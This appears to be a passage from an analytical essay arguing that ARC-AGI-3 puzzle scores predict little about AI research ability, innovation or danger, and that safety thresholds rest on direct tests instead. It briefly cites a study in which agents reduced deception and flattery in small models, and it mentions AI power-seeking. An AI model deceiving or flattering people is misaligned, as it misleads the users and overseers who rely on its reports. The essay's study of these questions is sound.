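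ARC-AGI-3 averages a model's scores from one run over 55 hidden games and deducts points for wasted moves, whereas in mathematics one correct proof is enough, however many attempts fail first. A model with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one proof in 500 independent attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). It would score about 1% on a benchmark that allowed one attempt at each of many such theorems.

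ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* partly anticipated the mismatch. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions, because models have read a great deal of it and a computer can check a formal proof. Models have no relevant knowledge of an unfamiliar game and get little feedback until they win a level.

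The same paper puts "paradigm-shifting innovation" well out of AI's reach, but later proofs make that harder to defend. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard ones is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. Her judgement that the method itself was new is very direct evidence of invention.

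In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a turning globe keeps its axis in place. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how the model proved that the answer is no by building an operation that keeps no such part. A formal version of the argument passed computer checks.

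These proofs show that AI can invent methods in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about fields such as biology, where testing an idea takes months and no program can check the answer.

They also raise a problem for the theory behind the benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* describes the ability to acquire new skills as a prerequisite for intelligence that can speed up innovation. If that is right, a model that proves a famous conjecture must have this ability, and the 7.78% score doesn't reflect it. Otherwise, models can innovate in some fields without the ability that ARC-AGI-3 measures. In either case, a low score doesn't rule out that a model can innovate.

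### More direct tests of research ability

Researchers have begun to test AI directly on research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for all models, which separates the ability to choose good experiments from programming skill.

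Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts, meaning it got as far with less than half the computing power. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The study directly measures one contributor to faster AI research, but it covers only eight tasks, and someone else had already chosen the problem in each.

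Judging safety research seems to be much harder for models. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

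In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models, and they did no better. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. In the same month, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3. The perfect score on those games evidently didn't come with judgement about safety proposals that matched the experts'.

Feedback may explain the contrast with *TasteVal*. A model that runs experiments can correct a bad idea after seeing the results, while *TASTE* requires it to judge a proposal that nobody has tried. People are also poor at judging untried proposals. When researchers carried out ideas that experts had already rated, those ratings predicted little about the outcome. So a low *TASTE* score shows that a model disagrees with experts, who may themselves be wrong about which proposals would work.

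It also doesn't show that models can't do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. These tasks had a clear measure of success, which much alignment research lacks.

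OpenAI has also measured how its agents do on its own staff's work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

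Because these are real tasks, the figures are more relevant than any puzzle score. But they are harder to compare over time, because staff choose what to hand over and may give harder tasks to better agents. If so, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. Agents could also finish more tasks without speeding up the laboratory, since the slowest remaining step may set the pace.

Between March and the autumn, success on OpenAI's research tasks doubled, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness rose by a factor of 125. The fact that both rose over the same few months doesn't show that one predicts the other. Someone who had used the growth in ARC-AGI-3 scores to estimate the growth in research success would have greatly overestimated it.

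### What safety thresholds rest on

AI companies publish frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judges that none has reached High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI published the card on 9 July, the date of GPT-5.6's 7.78% score on ARC-AGI-3. Concluding from that low score that the model couldn't be dangerous would have contradicted OpenAI's own assessment.

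The thresholds describe effects in the world. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model had High capability in self-improvement if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Figures such as the 46% above are relevant to whether a model meets that threshold, but an IQ of 136 isn't, because nobody knows how much research a model with that score can do.

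Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A few days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator, had examined internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

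The most direct evidence on whether AI could help people do dangerous biology comes from watching people work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models dated from mid-2025 and the participants were beginners, so the trial can't rule out a larger effect from newer models or among experts.

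None of these thresholds is a creativity score, an IQ or an ARC score. Four leading laboratories did publish ARC results in model cards in 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the 99.9% ARC result next to a 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. ARC Prize writes that its data "guide industry decisions about research, safety, and policy". These data may well influence what people expect of a model, but that is different from deciding which safeguards it needs.

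### Which inferences hold up

| Inference | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games | Supported | It did so on hidden games in two harnesses |
| The best models improved greatly at such games in the summer of 2026 | Supported | The rise is far too large for minor changes in testing to explain |
| A rising ARC score means that AI research is speeding up | Weak | Both rose in 2026, but so did most other measures of AI |
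| A high score on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) means better creative writing | Weak | The link across models shrinks after allowing for general capability and depends on the scoring software |
| A high DAT score means research ideas that work | Unsupported | The DAT had no significant link with rated ideas, and those ratings barely predict results |
| A high ARC score means good judgement about alignment research | Unsupported | GPT-6.2 scored 100% on the games and near or below chance on *TASTE* |
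| A low score on any of these tests means that a model isn't dangerous | Unsupported | GPT-5.6 needed safeguards for biology and cybersecurity when it scored 7.78% |
| A high score means that a model will seek power or deceive people | Unsupported | The tests measure ability, not inclination |

The weak inferences could become stronger with more data. A safety team might also reasonably run its direct tests earlier than planned if ARC scores suddenly jump. This requires only a loose link between the score and other abilities, and a false alarm does little harm. A policy of skipping the direct tests because the score stayed low would have failed in July 2026.

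Even the inferences that the scores support leave out cost, which anyone forecasting how widely people will use an ability also needs to know. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### What ARC-AGI-4 would need

ARC Prize plans to release a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, up to version five, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), which is based on an interview with ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop. After GPT-6 Astra's results, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how its next benchmarks could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It did not name ARC-AGI-4 or describe any tasks.

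Both subjects are closer to the forecasts that safety decisions need than puzzle games are. ARC Prize itself accepts that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. A closer subject isn't enough to make a test predictive, though. Four further changes would help:

1. **Name the outcome in advance.** ARC Prize could state at launch what a high score should predict, such as the efficiency of a model's experiments six months later. Others could then check.
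2. **Spread the scores out.** ARC Prize's results table has 19 entries with a score on version 3, from July to November 2026. Ten are at about 10% or lower and six are above 96%, which leaves three in between. A test can't predict differences among models that it scores almost the same.
3. **Test enough models on both measures.** Detecting a correlation of 0.5 four times out of five takes about 29 models, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Researchers would also have to remove general capability from the results, or the test might predict no more than an ordinary exam does.
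4. **Retest old models when the conditions change.** Running a few earlier models in each new harness, under each new scoring rule, would show how much of a rise came from the models.

Open-ended innovation also brings back the problem of who decides what counts as good. A game has a winning position and a checker can verify a proof, but to score a new research method, ARC Prize would have to either trust raters, whose first impressions predict little, or wait until somebody has tried the method. Waiting gives better evidence, but it may come too late to inform the decision it was needed for.
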